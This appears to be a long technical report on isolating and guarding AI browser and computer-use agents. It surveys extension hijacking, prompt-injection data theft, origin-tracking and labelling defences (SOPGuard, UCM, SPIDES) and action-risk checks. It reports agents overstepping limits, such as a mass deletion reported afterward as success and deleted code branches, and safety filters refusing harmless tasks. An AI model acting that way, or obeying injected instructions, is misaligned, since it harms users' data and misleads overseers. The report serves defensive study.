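The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains how the attack worked. In each product, a component inside the browser carries out the AI's actions and takes commands only from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Extensions aren't supposed to command that component, but they can alter web pages. Forever Security's extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there. It needed two common permissions, one to change web pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to change the browser's network traffic.

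The extension could control the agent in every product except Chrome. In Chrome and Comet it could read files on the user's computer, and in Chrome it could also switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. Forever Security is the only source for the findings on the other three products.

These were demonstrations, and they required the malicious extension to already be running in the victim's browser. An extension that can change every web page could read the user's open mail without an agent. BragJack therefore adds most to an attacker's access in Chrome and Comet, where the AI's component could read files that an extension normally can't. Still, running the agent in a profile with no other extensions removes the attack's main precondition.

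A clean browser profile for the agent may not be enough if the user directs it from another profile. In November, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported that extensions could abuse Dispatch, a feature that connects to the Claude desktop app, to approve prompts and run code through the app. The security of any agent that takes orders or approvals from a web page depends on the extensions that can alter that page.

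### Remote browsers

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's cloud. It uses none of the employee's open tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies, extensions or existing logins. It also cannot reach systems that are open only to the office network. An attacker who exploits an unpatched flaw in this browser does not gain access to the employee's laptop.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's cloud browser in July 2026. According to the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites or complete payments. If a site required either, the task stopped and ChatGPT returned the page for the user to continue. OpenAI's examples included checking restaurant availability. This arrangement suits the dinner errand, because the agent can find a table and the employee can pay the deposit.

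But even this version could use information from connected apps while working on websites. OpenAI's example was tracking a package with details from a connected email account. An agent with a signed-out browser and a connected mail app can still read the finance department's message and type it into a booking form. To isolate such an agent, the operator has to limit everything the model can read, including its apps and memories.

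OpenAI has since added sign-in. When a site requires a login, ChatGPT pauses and the user enters the password in a secure form, which sends it directly to the remote browser. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the model can't see the username or password and ChatGPT doesn't store them. This protects the password, but the agent then works in the signed-in session and can do almost anything the site lets the user do.

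The login also remains available for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie stored in the cloud browser is enough to enter the account without a password or second factor. After a few months of tasks, a remote browser could hold nearly as many logins as the user's everyday browser, on a computer that belongs to someone else. Users can delete the cookies for one site or all sites, and OpenAI advised users of the older ChatGPT agent to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. Deleting each login automatically at the end of the task would be a safer default, though users would have to sign in again every time.

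Some websites also block automated browsers, and OpenAI warns that a site may block ChatGPT even if the site works in the user's own browser. A remote agent may therefore be unable to book some restaurants that an extension could.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the agent a whole desktop with its own programs and files, such as the virtual Linux desktop that Anthropic describes for its computer use tool. Companies can also rent such machines. *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* (Hale, 2026) reports that customers can assign an agent its own Cloud PC, a Windows computer that runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) presents these machines as workspaces for people and agents.

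For the dinner errand, a virtual machine offers little more than a remote browser. It also starts without the employee's mail or card, so the agent gets stuck at the same steps, and signing in to the company mail gives the agent access to the same mailbox. The main advantage of a virtual machine is that if the agent downloads a restaurant's menu and the file is malicious, it opens the file on a machine that the operator can delete afterwards.

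A virtual machine on the employee's laptop may still reach the office network through the laptop's connection, so the operator has to block that access separately. The operator can also add an egress allowlist inside the virtual machine, but it has the same limits there as anywhere else.

### Authority that the task needs

Isolation can remove only the authority that a task does not need. Comparing menus requires no login, so using an empty browser removes nearly all the risk to the user's accounts. Booking the dinner requires some way to learn the dietary requirements, receive a confirmation and pay, and any agent that can do these things can also do them wrongly or for an attacker.

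Websites generally grant more access than an errand requires. To read one thread, the agent usually has to sign in to a mailbox containing thousands, and a company card may allow payments far larger than the deposit. Forwarding the agent only that thread and giving it a prepaid card limit its authority to roughly what the errand requires. These measures probably make the dinner errand safer than moving the same logins to another machine would.

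Even then, the agent has to be able to send the colleagues' dietary requirements and €240 to a stranger's website. That access is enough for a fraudulent restaurant page to steal both. A profile or virtual machine cannot prevent this, because the agent would be using the access that the employee meant it to have.

### When the user's files are the task

Computer-use agents are harder to isolate because users often want them to work with the files and programs on their own computers. Suppose an employee asks an agent to rename a year's worth of invoices and enter the totals in a spreadsheet. An agent in an empty virtual machine can't do this until someone copies the invoices into it.

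The agent can work on the user's own desktop. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a Computer Use plugin that lets the ChatGPT desktop app operate desktop programs. On a Mac, the plugin needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, which let it see the screen and control other programs. This setup gives the agent easy access to the invoices, but the agent may also see a private message that appears while it works.

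Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, a test feature in Windows that gives an agent a separate account on the user's computer. It is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. The agent works in its own Windows session with its own desktop and a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft says this is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations while still providing isolation.

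The agent's account has limited access to the user's personal directory, but it can request read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the December 2025 version, Windows asks for consent by default, but the user can choose to always allow or never allow each agent. The choice covers all six folders together, so an agent that needs one folder of invoices may get permission to change nearly everything that many people keep on their computers. The agent can also use any program installed for all users, although an administrator can install programs for particular accounts instead.

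In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a preview of Execution Containers, a newer system that allows finer limits on agents, so they can work without the full authority of the user's session. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels of isolation, from a single process or session to small virtual machines, which are planned.

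The system became generally available in October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a post from the Windows blog, explains that a developer or administrator specifies the files and network destinations an agent may use, and that the agent cannot change this policy. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent can read and change a website's source code but can only read the production server's configuration. If the agent tries to edit the configuration as a shortcut, the container blocks the edit. A similar rule for the invoice task would let the agent read the originals and write only to a new folder.

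Containers help less if they cover only part of what the agent does. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup for coding in which the agent stays in the user's session, while its tool calls and the code it runs can go inside containers. This suits a coding agent, which works mostly through commands. But an agent that clicks through the user's own mail program could do harm without running any code, and restricting its file access would not stop it from sending a message.

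For tasks that involve only files, the simplest protection is often to give the agent a copy. The employee can put a copy of the invoices in a virtual machine and check the agent's work before replacing the originals. The agent could still leak the copied invoices, but it couldn't damage the originals or read anything else on the computer. Copies are less useful for shared systems such as accounting software, where a change may reach the company's books as soon as the agent saves it.

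## Rules about sites and about data moving between them

Working on copies does not help with the team dinner, because the agent needs the real mail thread and the restaurant's real booking form in the same session. An operator can still make rules about which sites the agent may use for the errand and what data it may move between them.

### Permission for a whole site

The simplest rule allows or blocks an agent's access to a site. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains how this works in the company's browser extension, which has three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts. In "Automatically approve", a safety check reviews each action and Claude asks only when needed. "Skip all approvals" removes both the questions and the safety check.

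In manual mode, the older version of the extension's side panel starts each task with a plan that lists the websites Claude expects to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites without asking about every step, but it needs permission for any other site. Manual mode in the newer panel has no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action, allow everything on the website, or refuse. The newer panel defaults to automatic mode, so a user who never changes the setting will see few questions about sites.

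A plan made for one task is a better boundary than a permanent list, but Claude has to write it before searching for anything. For the dinner errand, Claude could name a search engine, a map and the company mail. It would have to request access to each restaurant's site later, and the employee would have to judge a site that neither of them had seen before.

The extension saves a site if the user chooses to always allow actions there. A settings page lists these sites and the history of permissions, and the user can revoke any of them. Even on a saved site, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information, or granting an authorization. Claude would leave the restaurant's deposit to the employee because Anthropic bars it from making purchases in any mode.

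Claude cannot open adult sites or known sources of pirated content, and it asks before opening financial sites. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in these categories and asks users to report them.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, administrators can set an allowlist and a blocklist for everyone in their organization. The lists apply to both the Chrome extension and the browser built into the Claude desktop app, and a user's own permissions cannot override the blocklist. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page opens under a warning banner with Claude's tools switched off. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and widening it over time. For organizations that have enabled HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, the extension is off by default. After an owner turns it on, Claude still can't open any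 site until the owner allows specific sites or changes that default.

All these permissions treat each site separately. If an employee has given the agent standing permission to use the mail site and now allows a restaurant's site, both decisions may be sensible, but together they let the agent type the contents of one site into the other. A permission granted for a task in March still applies to an unrelated task in November. It also covers everything on the page, since Claude works from screenshots and Anthropic says it can't filter out the sensitive parts.

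### Chrome's origin sets

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a rule Google has designed for Chrome that separates reading from acting. Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent's model, Gemini, may receive content from read-only origins. On read-writable origins, the agent may also click and type. Data from either set can therefore go only to read-writable origins.

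When the agent proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. Google keeps this component away from web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. The agent can draw on pages the user has explicitly shared when it proposes origins, but it can't add an origin by itself. Chrome also checks the new origin when a page, on its own, sends the browser there.

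An attacker can still try to get an origin approved by making it look relevant. For example, a hostile review might send the agent to a second booking site, which the agent could plausibly need to arrange a dinner. But this is harder than sending the agent to an arbitrary server, and the relevance requirement rules out most of the employee's signed-in accounts, such as the bank.

Chrome also withholds the content of any frame whose origin is outside the readable set, so the agent doesn't see an advertisement framed in a restaurant's page. That would prevent the thefts through frames that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated in other browsers, unless the gating function had approved the frame's origin. It would not hide a hostile review, which has the same origin as the rest of the page.

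Separating reading from writing would greatly reduce the number of routes data could take between sites during the dinner errand. Suppose the errand involves twelve sites. If the agent can read and write on all of them, each can receive data from the other eleven, which makes 132 possible routes. If it can write only on the search engine, the mail site and the chosen restaurant's site, 33 routes remain. The errand needs only one of these for private data, the route from the mail site to the restaurant's site.

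Parker says Google first shipped a simpler version without this separation. It tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how users' tasks interacted with the limits before tuning them. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins. Their result fits the simpler version, although Chrome might instead have judged the test frames relevant.

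Chrome's public source code gives some indication of what came later. In June 2026, the settings file for the agent in Chromium (2025) turned on checks for navigation between origins and a prompt to the user before sensitive sites. But the setting that confirms each move to a new origin was off by default. So was a "dark launch" option, which code comments describe as asking Google's server about a new origin and only logging the answer. Google can change such settings remotely for some or all users, so the file does not show which settings any particular user had.

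In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Google was extending Chrome's site isolation by limiting an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task. The post doesn't mention a separate read-only set. Google's public statements therefore support the claim that Chrome limits the agent's origins, but not the claim that the full two-set design has reached users.

Companies have a cruder control. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* help page names policies that let administrators specify the addresses where the agent may or may not act. When Google wrote that page, the agent was not yet available to users of company-managed browsers.

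### Tracking where data came from

Even the full version of Agent Origin Sets lets data from any readable site reach any writable one. An agent keeps what it reads in its history, so it can copy a card number from a shop's page into a public comment an hour later. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each transfer.

The SOPBench benchmark measures how often agents move private information from one site to another. It covers two kinds of violation. In a passive violation, which involves no attacker, a user asks the agent to summarize a page and write the summary into a text box there, and the agent includes private text from another site's frame. In an attacker-caused violation, the user first has the agent do something harmless with private information on one site. The agent then visits a second site, where a prompt injection tells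 it to write that information into the page.

The researchers paired ten kinds of private page, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, with five destinations: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages were imitations generated by GPT-5.4, which kept real people's data out of the tests. The researchers tested five browsers, using six models in total. They ran each of the three open-source browsers 100 times on every pair, but Perplexity's Comet and ChatGPT Atlas only three times because a person had to operate them. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data specified in the injection.

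Every browser leaked data, and Atlas did so in 99 of its 150 runs. Google Forms were the easiest destination, with 29 leaks in 30 runs, perhaps because the attacker controls the whole form and forms normally ask for personal details. Handwritten injections got BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to move data from a personnel site to Reddit in 3% of runs with GPT-5.4 as its model. The rate rose to 49% when another model repeatedly revised the injections.

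Passive violations occurred in every run, but the researchers tested only BrowserOS and only the case with a frame. They saw none when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection. Without an attacker, an agent therefore seems unlikely to carry data to the wrong site, though it may not notice that part of a page belongs to someone else.

Their defence, SOPGuard, adds a record of origins to the browser and works in four steps:

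1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new text inherits all their origins.
3. When the agent is about to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with that page's origin.
4. If any of them differs, SOPGuard stops the action and asks the user, naming both sites.

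The second step is the difficult one. SOPGuard could avoid it by assuming that everything the agent writes depends on everything it has read, but after a few sites nearly every form would trigger a question. Asking the model instead produces far fewer false alarms. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the inferred origins scored at least 0.955 against human judgments, where 1 is perfect.

SOPGuard cut the violation rate in BrowserOS to 0.00 in both the passive and the attacker-caused tests. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the agent's scores on four benchmarks did not change by a statistically detectable amount. Injection detectors were a worse alternative. None of the five that Wang and colleagues tried had both few misses and few false alarms.

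By design, SOPGuard allows any transfer that the user approves, so its violation rate of zero would not include a theft that an employee approved by mistake. The check also relies on a model that an attacker may be able to mislead. Wang and colleagues tested injections that also aimed to corrupt the record of origins. When another model kept revising these injections, the violation rate rose slightly, but the attack took many more attempts. They acknowledge that stronger attacks of this kind may exist.

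### Two cases where the origin is the wrong test

A more basic problem is that checking whether data crosses between sites is a poor way to tell if the transfer is harmful. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmless transfer between sites and an example of a harmful transfer within one site.

In the harmless case, a user asks the agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent finds the speaker on a deals site and types its name into a shopping search engine. The name is public, and the user asked for the comparison, but the text has crossed between origins. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs, requesting approval 33 times in total.

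The harmful case takes place on one social network, where a direct message contains an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile are on the same origin, so SOPGuard did not prompt the user, and the address became public in all 25 runs. The mail site in the dinner errand has the same weakness, because a message from the finance department and the form for writing to a stranger share an origin.

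A better rule would depend on who wrote a piece of text and who may read it. The general method is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. It labels data with both facts and blocks actions that would violate the restrictions they set. In a browser, the labels have to apply to parts of a page, because one page can contain a shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card.

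### Hiding the untrusted parts of a page

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents UCM, a system that treats text on a page according to who wrote it. UCM replaces any part of the page that the site's owner can't vouch for with a placeholder such as "user comment". The model that controls the browser never reads the comment, so it can't follow an instruction written there.

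When a task depends on the hidden text, the agent sends a question to a second, quarantined model that can read that text but can't use the browser. The answer has to be a number, a date, yes or no, or one of a fixed set of options. The agent can therefore learn that a restaurant's rating is 4.2 without reading any sentences from a hostile review.

On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run. About 15% of tasks cost less with it, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to less clutter on the page. In a separate test, no injection succeeded.

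UCM does nothing to protect private data, and a false answer can still do harm even if it is only a number or a "yes". If the agent asks whether a product has good reviews, an attacker who controls the reviews can make the answer yes, and the agent may then buy the product. In this attack, called data injection, the attacker falsifies a fact that the agent relies on instead of giving the agent an instruction.

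### Labels for trust and for readers

SPIDES, released in October 2026, adds rules about private data and about what the agent may do after seeing untrusted text. Zverev is a lead author on both papers, and most of the SPIDES team work at Microsoft.

Each part of a page has two labels. The integrity label is trusted if the site's operator vouches for the content and untrusted otherwise. The reader label lists the user and any web origins that may receive the content. On a shop's page, the price might be trusted and readable by anyone, a customer's review untrusted and readable by anyone, and the saved card trusted but readable only by the user and the shop.

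SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is everything the model has seen so far in the task. The context starts out trusted and open to anyone. SPIDES hides a piece of content behind a placeholder if showing it would make this label stricter. That happens when the context is trusted and the content is not, or when the context's current readers include someone who may not read the content. On the shop's page, the agent therefore sees the price but only placeholders for the review and the card.

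The agent has three ways to use hidden content. It can put a placeholder into a form, and the software fills in the real text without showing it to the model. It can pass the content to a quarantined model, whose answer also stays hidden. Or it can ask to see the content, but then its context takes on the stricter label for the rest of the task. For example, once the agent reads the review, its context is untrusted.

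The labels then determine what the agent may do without asking. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats those sites more strictly because the user may be signed in there.

| What the agent wants to do | When SPIDES allows it without asking |
|---|---|
| Read the current page | Always |
| Click, submit or open a page on a listed site | If no untrusted content could have influenced the action |
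| Fill in a form on any site without submitting it | If no untrusted content could have influenced the action, or if that site may read all the data involved |
| Click, submit or open a page on an unlisted site | On the same condition as filling in a form |
| Run its own code in the browser | Never |

In the first counterexample, SPIDES allows the speaker's name to cross because the name is public. It asked for no approval in 21 of the 25 runs. In the second, the agent's context becomes untrusted once it reads the hostile message. The agent may still type the recovery address into the profile because both are on the same site, but saving the change requires a click on a listed site, which SPIDES blocks. Together with masking, blocking the click prevented the disclosure in all 25 runs.

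In the dinner errand, the rules make the order of steps matter. Suppose the company mail is on the list and the restaurants are not. The agent can open the mail first, while its context is clean, and keep the dietary requirements behind a placeholder. It can then read any number of restaurants' pages. When it puts the requirements into a booking form, SPIDES asks the employee, because the restaurant is not a permitted reader. If the agent returns to the mail for the confirmation, SPIDES asks again, because something on a restaurant's page may have caused it to go back.

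### A test that assumes the model always loses

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet to compare the defences. It is a closed set of 28 linked websites with a correct label for every element. The user trusts 16 of the sites, including every one where they have an account. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between origins. It also has 56 attacks, half aimed at harmful actions and half at stealing data. The attacker may own a site, post on one as an ordinary user, or control a frame such as an advertisement.

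The test assumes a worst-case attacker, who decides what the model does next whenever it reads text the attacker controls. For the 50 attacks that use instructions, the test software replaced the model's own choice with a fixed series of harmful actions. For the other six, which were data injections, the researchers used the models' real responses. The success rates therefore measure how much protection is left after the model has been fooled. They are much higher than a real attacker could expect against a model that resists most injections, so they are a poor guide to how often each system would fail in practice.

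The completion rates in this table combine Zverev and colleagues' separate results for tasks that do and don't depend on hidden data.

| | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% |
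| Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% |
| Attacks that succeeded, range over the five models | 57.5–95.7% | 53.2–73.2% | 4.6–6.8% | 0% |

SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks. With the two GPT models and Sonnet 5, the completion rate was between 5 and 11 percentage points lower than with no defence. With Opus 5.5 it was higher, because Anthropic's safety filters refused some harmless tasks whose attachments contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the attachments from the main model.

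UCM stopped every injected instruction, but data injections, its only failures, succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. It also completed far fewer tasks on MicroNet than on its own test sites, probably because many MicroNet tasks need an answer in words. A modified version of UCM, which let the quarantined model return hidden text, blocked every attack. It completed more tasks than the original with most of the five models but slightly fewer with Opus 5. SPIDES completed more tasks than either version with all five models.

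SPIDES had zero successful attacks because of its rules, so the result should also hold against new kinds of attack. Anthropic's zero in 1,100 browser attempts has no such basis. But SPIDES's result depends on correct labels and on the researchers' assumption that the user never approves a harmful request. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. It also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 a task.

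### Does the list come back?

SPIDES needs a list of trusted sites and labels from their operators, so it partly shares the problem with allowlists, because somebody has to name the trusted sites before the agent starts. SPIDES may therefore seem to still rely on a perimeter, only in a different place.

SPIDES needs a list of only the sites where the user has an account, whereas an egress allowlist has to contain every site that the task needs. People can name the sites where they have accounts before a task starts, since many of them are already in a password manager. The agent can still use unlisted sites. For example, it can open a little-known restaurant's website, read the menu and fill in the form. SPIDES treats everything there as untrusted, and from then on restricts what that text can lead the agent to do.

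This seems like the right way to handle destinations, and it removes the main obstacle to open-web tasks, but it handles accounts less well. People have accounts on many sites, and in the figures for Perplexity's Comet, account management was among the kinds of request least concentrated on a few sites. If the user forgets to list one of these sites, SPIDES treats the private data there as public and the agent's clicks there as harmless. If the user lists a dishonest site, its operator can mark an attacker's text as trusted. A longer list also causes more interruptions, because an agent that has read a stranger's page has to ask before it clicks anything on a listed site.

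The labels are a harder problem than the list. On a listed site, SPIDES treats anything without a label as trusted and open to anyone. If the company's mail provider never adds labels, a hostile email counts as trusted and the finance department's messages count as public. Leaving the provider off the list makes the emails untrusted, but the finance messages still count as public, so either way SPIDES would not stop the agent from sending them to a stranger. The user therefore can't get this protection for a mailbox unless the mail provider adds labels.

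There is some reason to expect large sites to cooperate. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and covered all the untrusted regions with 15 to 30 rules per site. They also cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic. The many small businesses that make an allowlist impractical would have to do nothing, because SPIDES can leave them unlisted. This is an advantage over ceLLMate, which depends on websites to describe what their requests do.

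If an operator doesn't cooperate, software could guess the labels. Nikolić and colleagues had a model infer from a page's structure, with the text removed, which regions were untrusted, and they report high agreement with the human labels on the same three sites. But one wrong label can expose a mailbox, so guessed labels can't guarantee protection. A safer default would treat unlabelled content on a listed site as untrusted and private to that site. This would protect the mailbox without the provider's help, but the user would have to answer many more questions.

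### What correct labels still allow

Reader labels name whole origins, so they can't distinguish two people who use the same site. The mail server is allowed to read a message whether the agent is sending it to a colleague or a thief. SPIDES catches the theft only because untrusted text influenced the click on "Send".

SPIDES also works from the text outline of a page and doesn't cover agents that rely on screenshots. This leaves out pages that draw their controls as a picture, and it leaves out computer-use agents in general, since a spreadsheet or a desktop mail program has no HTML for an operator to label.

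SPIDES mostly doesn't stop mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker's involvement. If no untrusted content has influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it send private data anywhere, on the assumption that the user's request must have led to the transfer. It would therefore allow an agent that misread the request to send private data to the whole company.

The rules would also have allowed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the police site were unlisted, the agent could submit the form because the tip contained nothing private. If the site were listed and its operator had labelled the page as trusted, the agent could submit it because nothing untrusted had influenced the agent. The tip was harmful because it was false, and the labels record only where the words came from and who may read them.

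## Telling harmless actions from consequential ones

Stopping a false police tip requires checking what the agent is about to do, as well as where its words came from. Action classification sorts each action by its likely effect before it runs. Harmless actions, such as scrolling through a menu, go ahead. For consequential actions, such as paying a deposit, the software blocks the action, runs a stricter check or asks the user.

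An errand like the team dinner may take a couple of hundred actions, and only a few of them change anything important. If software could reliably pick out those few, the agent could visit any site and the employee would need to review only those actions.

### What counts as consequential

The simplest test is whether an action only reads a website or also changes something there. This test flags harmless actions, such as adding an item to a basket or changing a page's language, and misses some harmful ones, because just opening an address can send out private data. Most schemes therefore also consider whether the user can undo the action, and whether it spends money, reveals information or changes who has access to something.

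*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these in a three-level scale, which annotators applied to 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. "Safe" actions, such as typing a review without submitting it, have trivial effects that the user can undo at once. "Low" actions, such as logging out, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. "High" actions, such as sending an email, posting a review or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible effects, including any that involve other people or carry legal or financial risk.

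Other schemes use different criteria. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a small model for computer use, defines a "critical point" as a binding transaction or agreement that needs the user's permission. When booking a flight, the agent reaches this point after it finds the ticket and before it buys it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions by how far the user can undo them. Clearing a draft text field is reversible, making a booking can be compensated for by cancelling it, and completing a financial settlement is irreversible.

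Some evidence suggests that users consider more than the size of the stakes when deciding whether they want an agent to ask for confirmation. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. Their demand for confirmation was no higher for the task framed as having the highest stakes than for the low-stakes tasks, but it was higher for a task with an irreversible effect that outsiders could see. The study couldn't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility because the same task had both.

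*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) labels actions by their fit with the user's task, which is separate from whether they are consequential. Paying a deposit to the right restaurant fits the task and is still consequential, while opening an irrelevant news page is off-task and harmless.

### Four hard cases

Some actions are difficult to classify even with all these dimensions.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Money | Disclosure | Access rights |
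|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking "Delete" | Depends on the page's scripts | No | No | Possibly |
| Opening an account-confirmation link | Sometimes | No | Shows that someone reads the address | Possibly |
| Saving a draft | Usually | No | Only if others can see the draft | No |
| Accepting terms | Depends on the terms | Possibly later | Possibly | Possibly |

A page's scripts determine what a click does, regardless of the button's label. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) grades clicks by their results. On one page it tested, three Delete links opened the same confirmation dialog, so the first click deleted nothing. On another site, a Delete link might delete a file immediately. A script can also replace a button after the agent has taken its screenshot.

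Some links trigger an action as soon as the browser opens them. Links in emails can confirm an account or cancel a subscription this way, and in the Trail of Bits demonstration, opening a link silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. Yet opening a link usually counts as reading, and WebGuard's examples of safe actions include clicking links to move between pages.

A draft in the employee's own mailbox is easy to delete, and nobody else sees it. A rule against writing to a server would still flag it, because the mail program saves the draft by sending it to one. A draft in a shared document is riskier because colleagues may read it before the agent deletes it. Even an unsaved draft is safe only on a trustworthy page, because a page's scripts can read what the agent types.

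An agent can commit an employee to a cancellation fee just by ticking a box to accept terms. It can also commit the employee by leaving a default unchanged. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) counts consent, subscriptions and data sharing as commitments, and warns that they can arise from a preselected option or a missed opt-out. If a booking form has a paid newsletter already ticked, clicking "Continue" is consequential because it also signs the employee up for the newsletter.

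All these cases arise because the same interface action can have different effects. A computer-use agent's click at the point (246, 1023) could open a menu on one page and delete an account on the next. To tell the difference, software also needs information from the screen, the agent's plan, or the request that the browser sends to the website.

### Judging the screen

Given a page or a screenshot of it, a model can estimate what a proposed action will do. This works on any website without the owner's help, and on desktop programs too.

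*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guard that relies partly on a fairly crude visual check. It crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click and compares it with pictures of typical buttons. The dangerous examples have red backgrounds and labels such as "Delete All", and the safe ones include green buttons marked "Save", but a website can make its buttons any colour. The guard also has a written list of safe actions, which includes replying to an email's sender. Under WebGuard's scheme, sending that reply would be high-risk.

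*SeerGuard* (2026) has a model predict the result of an action on a phone before rating the action's risk. This addresses the gap more directly, but the rating depends on how accurate the prediction is.

According to Anthropic, the model that screens actions in Claude in Chrome's "Automatically approve" mode has access to the latest screenshot. It checks for risky actions and hidden malicious instructions. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step.

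Fixed rules supplement this check. Anthropic prohibits Claude from creating accounts or permanently deleting emails in any mode, and requires explicit permission before it changes permission settings. Applying these rules still requires recognizing that a particular click creates an account or empties the trash. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or switch to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

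A misleading label or a prompt injection aimed at the check itself can deceive a model that looks at the page. Anthropic's guides to the extension don't give error rates for the screening. The closest figures are for a similar check in Claude Code. Anthropic built that check partly because the coding agent had sometimes done more than its users intended, in one case deleting remote branches of a code project after misreading an instruction.

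The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's results for this two-stage check. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rates from only 52 examples.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a much harsher test that placed targets the user had authorized next to similar ones the user had not. The check missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones. Ordinary work contains fewer such lookalikes, so 81% is a poor estimate of the everyday miss rate. But a misled browser agent may face this kind of choice, such as between two email threads with similar names.

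### Tests of recognition

An agent's own judgment can't reliably replace a separate check. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Flash performing an irreversible mass deletion without asking for confirmation, then reporting success. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found damage from irreversible actions in all six model families across 2,128 runs of nine models, though more capable models caused damage on fewer tasks. No task caused damage on every run, so an agent that passes a test once may still fail the same task next time. The paper concludes that every run needs a check at the moment the agent commits to an action.

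In mid-2025, WebGuard (Zheng et al.) found that leading models classified fewer than 60% of actions correctly and caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. A typical mistake was to treat a "Checkout" button as the purchase itself when it only opened the next page. Training a small model on the WebGuard data raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. Separate checks have improved since then, but the results depend heavily on the test.

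*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) reports better results on MobileVeto, a test built from 210 harmful runs on phones, each paired with a harmless run in which the user authorized the same operations. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, let through 3.4% of the steps that committed a violation and blocked 7.6% of the harmless runs at least once. It had an advantage because its instructions included app-specific rules and the researchers had used it to prepare training data for their own guard.

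MobileVeto treats some buttons as "commit-ambiguous" because, for example, "Send" might transfer the money or only open a confirmation page. Zhang and colleagues labelled such steps safe but did not penalize a guard for calling them unsafe, so some of the confusion that WebGuard found would not lower a guard's score on this test.

A guard also needs more than a picture of the button, because the user may have authorized a step in one case and not in another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 35 pairs of identical steps, one authorized and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the guard blocked the unauthorized step and allowed the other. A small guard got 22 pairs right when it kept a running record of what the user had authorized, and seven when it didn't.

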